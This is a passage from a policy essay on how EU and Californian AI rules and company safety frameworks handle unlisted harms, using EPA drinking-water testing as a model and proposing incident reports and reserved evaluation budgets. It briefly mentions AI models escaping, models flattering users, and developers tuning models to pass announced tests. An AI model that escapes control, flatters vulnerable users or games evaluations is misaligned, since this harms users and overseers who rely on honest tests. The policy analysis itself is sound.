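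xAI's policy of 31 December (xAI, 2025) discussed two broad categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. Six months later, xAI (2026) named four domains and credited them to "early analysis", explaining in a footnote that the analysis followed the Code. The company added that it "may identify and assess other risks". It also promised to keep assessing "whether there are other risk domains where significant or severe risks may arise", the same words Google had used in April. Another sentence, on the risk that remains after safeguards, is identical to one of OpenAI's. The METR (2025) template also includes wording on further risks, so a company can adopt such a clause without having looked for any.

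The fixed list had a much clearer effect on company policies. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* observed that no company's framework fully covered all four risks at the time. Anthropic and xAI have since published policies that do.

The open clause may have had effects that only the AI Office can see, in the model reports that companies send it. But under the European Commission's text, companies are expected to justify the risks they identify as systemic, and it is unclear whether they must also give a reason for each risk they drop. A revised Code could require companies to publish the list of risks they considered, with a sentence or two explaining each one they dropped. This would add little work, since signatories already have to compile the list.

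Companies also have a legal reason to keep their promises vague. California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, so "may assess" is safer to write than "will assess". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave such discretionary wording lower scores. It scored all twelve companies between 0% and 10% for finding new kinds of risk. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 suggested that red teaming might reveal some, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks", but none described a procedure. The paper did not assess the policies that OpenAI and xAI published in 2026.

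A company could fairly object that it doesn't know what an adequate search involves. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe the methods for anticipating misuse as immature and say that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. But they also point to a growing number of published catalogues of AI harms, including some on chatbots and mental health. A regulator could ask each company to go through one of these catalogues and record what it decided about each entry and why. Some companies would treat this as box-ticking, but outsiders could challenge a bad written reason more easily than they could challenge a company that had said nothing.

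### Reviews on a timetable

Under the Code, a signatory must review its framework at least every 12 months after it releases a model, or sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that the framework is inadequate. It must check whether staff followed its procedures and whether those procedures suit the model's risks, taking into account how it expects people to use the model over the next year. If it changes the framework, it must record how and why. The company pays for the review, which mostly takes the time of its policy and legal staff.

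The first of these reviews was due in the second half of 2026 at the earliest. None is publicly known to have added a risk, but the Code does not require companies to publish them. The Code's chairs proposed reviewing the Code itself every two years, which would put the first such review in mid-2027. California's first yearly recommendations are due at the start of 2027 and will not cover the law's list of dangers. The official procedures have therefore produced no known change to either list.

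Companies revise their own policies much more often. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* lists four versions of the policy between May 2024 and April 2026, about one every eight months. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists six versions in two and a half years. In a statement on the Code, Anthropic argued that the best policies can adapt as the technology changes. Its example was a revision that clarified which attackers one of its security standards covers. That revision was useful, but it did not concern unlisted harms.

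Google DeepMind (2025) added manipulation to its list of risks in September 2025, but its April 2026 version introduced lower warning levels only for dangers already on the list. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in its 2025 revision. Regular reviews can therefore improve the tests for listed risks, or shorten the list, without anyone asking what is missing. They would be more useful if reviewers had to name the unlisted harm that caused the most serious incidents in the past year and explain why it should stay off the list.

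### Testing water for a changing list

American drinking water law takes the choice of subject away from the organisations that do the testing. Since 1996, Congress has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to choose up to 30 contaminants every five years from among those with no legal limit. Water utilities then test for them:

1. The EPA specifies the laboratory method and the lowest concentration that utilities must report, so that the results are comparable.
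2. Larger utilities and a sample of smaller ones collect and analyse water. Large utilities pay for their own tests, and the EPA pays the laboratory costs of small ones.
3. The EPA publishes the results and uses them to help decide whether to set a legal limit.
4. It then chooses contaminants for the next round.

Under this rule, utilities tested between 2013 and 2015 for six PFAS, which belong to a large group of long-lasting industrial chemicals used in products such as non-stick coatings and firefighting foam. About 4% of the utilities found at least one. The results were the first national data on PFAS in tap water, and the EPA drew on them in 2024 when it set legal limits for PFOA and PFOS, the two best-known PFAS.

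But the process was slow. In 2000, the manufacturer 3M announced that it would phase out PFOS, which had turned up in people's blood across the country. The EPA had a standard laboratory method for PFAS by 2009, but it had settled the list for its second round of tests in 2007, so PFAS weren't tested for until the third. The legal limits came in 2024, 24 years after 3M's announcement. The EPA gave utilities until 2029 to meet them and said in 2025 that it would propose an extension to 2031.

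The first PFAS tests were also not sensitive enough. Utilities had to report PFOA only at 20 parts per trillion or more, and PFOS at 40 or more. The legal limit for each is now 4. A utility with 30 parts per trillion of PFOS in its water would have reported none, although that is more than seven times the current limit. The next tests, from 2023 to 2025, covered 29 PFAS and lowered the reporting level to 4 parts per trillion for both PFOA and PFOS.

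An AI regulator could copy the rule by naming two or three unlisted harms each year and requiring every large developer to run the same test for them. If the regulator named emotional dependence, a company could no longer avoid testing for it by deciding that it isn't a systemic risk. After the tests, the regulator would decide whether to add the harm to the permanent list. Each testing requirement would expire, which would partly address the worry that lists will grow until nobody can check the results.

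A five-year cycle would be far too slow for AI, since developers replace their models within months. The regulator would also need a sound test before each round. A chemist can measure PFOS the same way in every town, but a test of dependence designed for a companion app may not suit a coding assistant. A developer might also train its model to do well on the announced test without making it safer for users.

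### Testers who choose their own subject

A rotating list still covers only harms that someone thought to add. GenX, a newer PFAS chemical, was not on the list for the 2013–2015 tests. Scientists from the EPA and North Carolina State University found it in the Cape Fear River after searching for unfamiliar chemicals, not just known ones. In 2017, a local newspaper reported that GenX was in the region's drinking water. The EPA included it in the tests that began in 2023.

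The EU Code's open-ended testing is a poor substitute for a search beyond the list, because it covers only risks that a company has already identified. The Code doesn't require anyone to assign a tester to look for other risks.

The same limit applies to outside evaluators who study a model after its release. The Code gives them strong protections. Signatories must give them free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. But the access is only for studying an identified systemic risk, and the company decides how many evaluators to admit and on what criteria. The Commission could reserve some places for evaluators who choose their own subject. This would cost developers little, but someone would have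 to pay the evaluators. A developer that paid them directly could favour those whose interests suited it, so a public fund or a levy on all large developers would be better.

There is some evidence that outsiders would use this freedom to study unlisted harms. Independent groups published early measurements of Grok's sexualised images, and academics have tested models for bias in more detail than most developers report. Those groups could work with public products, but they would need special access to compare a model with and without its safeguards.

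Even good testers will miss rare faults. If a fault appears in one conversation in 1,000, testers who hold 1,000 separate conversations have about a 63% chance of seeing it, and those who hold 3,000 have about a 95% chance. They must also recognise it as a fault, which is hard if they see it only once. Short conversations, however many, would not reveal a harm that builds up over months.

A company can also test for unlisted harms by interpreting a listed risk broadly. xAI measures sycophancy as part of its work on loss of control because it thinks a tendency to flatter could make such scenarios worse. This is a form of spillover, but a test designed to address loss of control may not show how flattery affects a vulnerable user.

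### From incident reports to new tests

The EU Code's rules on incidents cover much more than its list of four risks. A signatory must report within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, even indirectly, in someone's death. It has 15 days if the model was involved in serious harm to someone's mental health or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. It must also look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts and research papers, and investigate their causes. The results then inform its next search for systemic risks. A death linked to a chatbot could therefore lead a company to test for a harm it had dismissed.

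The company pays for the investigation, and the regulator needs staff to read the reports. The main drawback is that the process usually starts after someone has suffered, as happened with emotional reliance at OpenAI. Reporting near misses would give earlier warning, but the Code does not require an incident report for a near miss alone, and the company may only have to update its report on the model.

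Narrow definitions of reportable incidents limit what regulators can learn, and California's definition excluded even the escape of OpenAI's models. *Trust but Verify* says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI's internal response plan covers more kinds of incident than the law requires it to report, so the company already has some of the information regulators are missing.

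A very broad definition of an incident would produce more reports than anyone could read. If every sign of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT counted, there would be more than a million reports a week, based on OpenAI's estimates. Regulators could instead ask for full reports on the most serious cases and yearly totals for the rest, broken down by type of harm. The totals would reveal harms that affect many people but are too mild in each case to trigger a full report.

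Someone must also have a duty to respond to a warning, or it can be ignored, as happened after the stuck valve at Davis-Besse. After several similar incidents, a rule could give a company 90 days to either build a test or explain to the regulator why a test would not help.

### Reserving a tenth of the budget

The people who could build new tests may be busy with the listed risks. A rule could require large developers to reserve a tenth of their evaluation budget for unlisted harms.

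Suppose a developer spends 200 weeks of staff time on evaluations before a release, split equally among four listed risks. The reserve would move 20 of those weeks to two unlisted harms, such as emotional dependence and discrimination. Suppose also that the model has ten serious faults in each of the six areas, and that every five weeks of work on an area uncovers a fifth of the faults still hidden there.

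| | Staff time without the reserve | Faults found | Staff time with the reserve | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four listed risks | 200 weeks | 35.7 | 180 weeks | 34.6 |
| Two unlisted harms | None | 0 | 20 weeks | 7.2 |

The developer misses about one more fault in the listed areas but finds about seven in the others. This is because the developer was finding very little in the last five weeks on each listed risk, and finds the most obvious faults in the first five weeks on a new subject.

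If the average listed fault would do more than about seven times as much damage as the average unlisted one, the result could reverse, and the company should keep all 200 weeks for the listed risks. Someone who fears a biological attack might put the ratio far higher. A regulator could avoid this dispute by requiring the company to add time instead of moving it. With about 222 weeks in total, 11% more testing time, the company could keep 200 for the listed risks and still reserve a tenth of the total for unlisted ones.

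The reserve also works less well at a small developer. If the company had only 20 weeks to begin with, it would still be finding obvious problems in the listed areas, so it would give up 0.7 of a fault there to find 0.9 in the others.

Companies could evade the rule by relabelling tests they already run, such as checks for false statements that customers would have demanded anyway. Managers might also treat a tenth as the maximum. To make both harder, a regulator could let an outside body choose some of the subjects and require the company to publish the results. A percentage also achieves little when the total is small. For a safety team as small as xAI's in 2025, a tenth of the staff's time would have been little more than a day a week, so the rule would also need to set a minimum amount.
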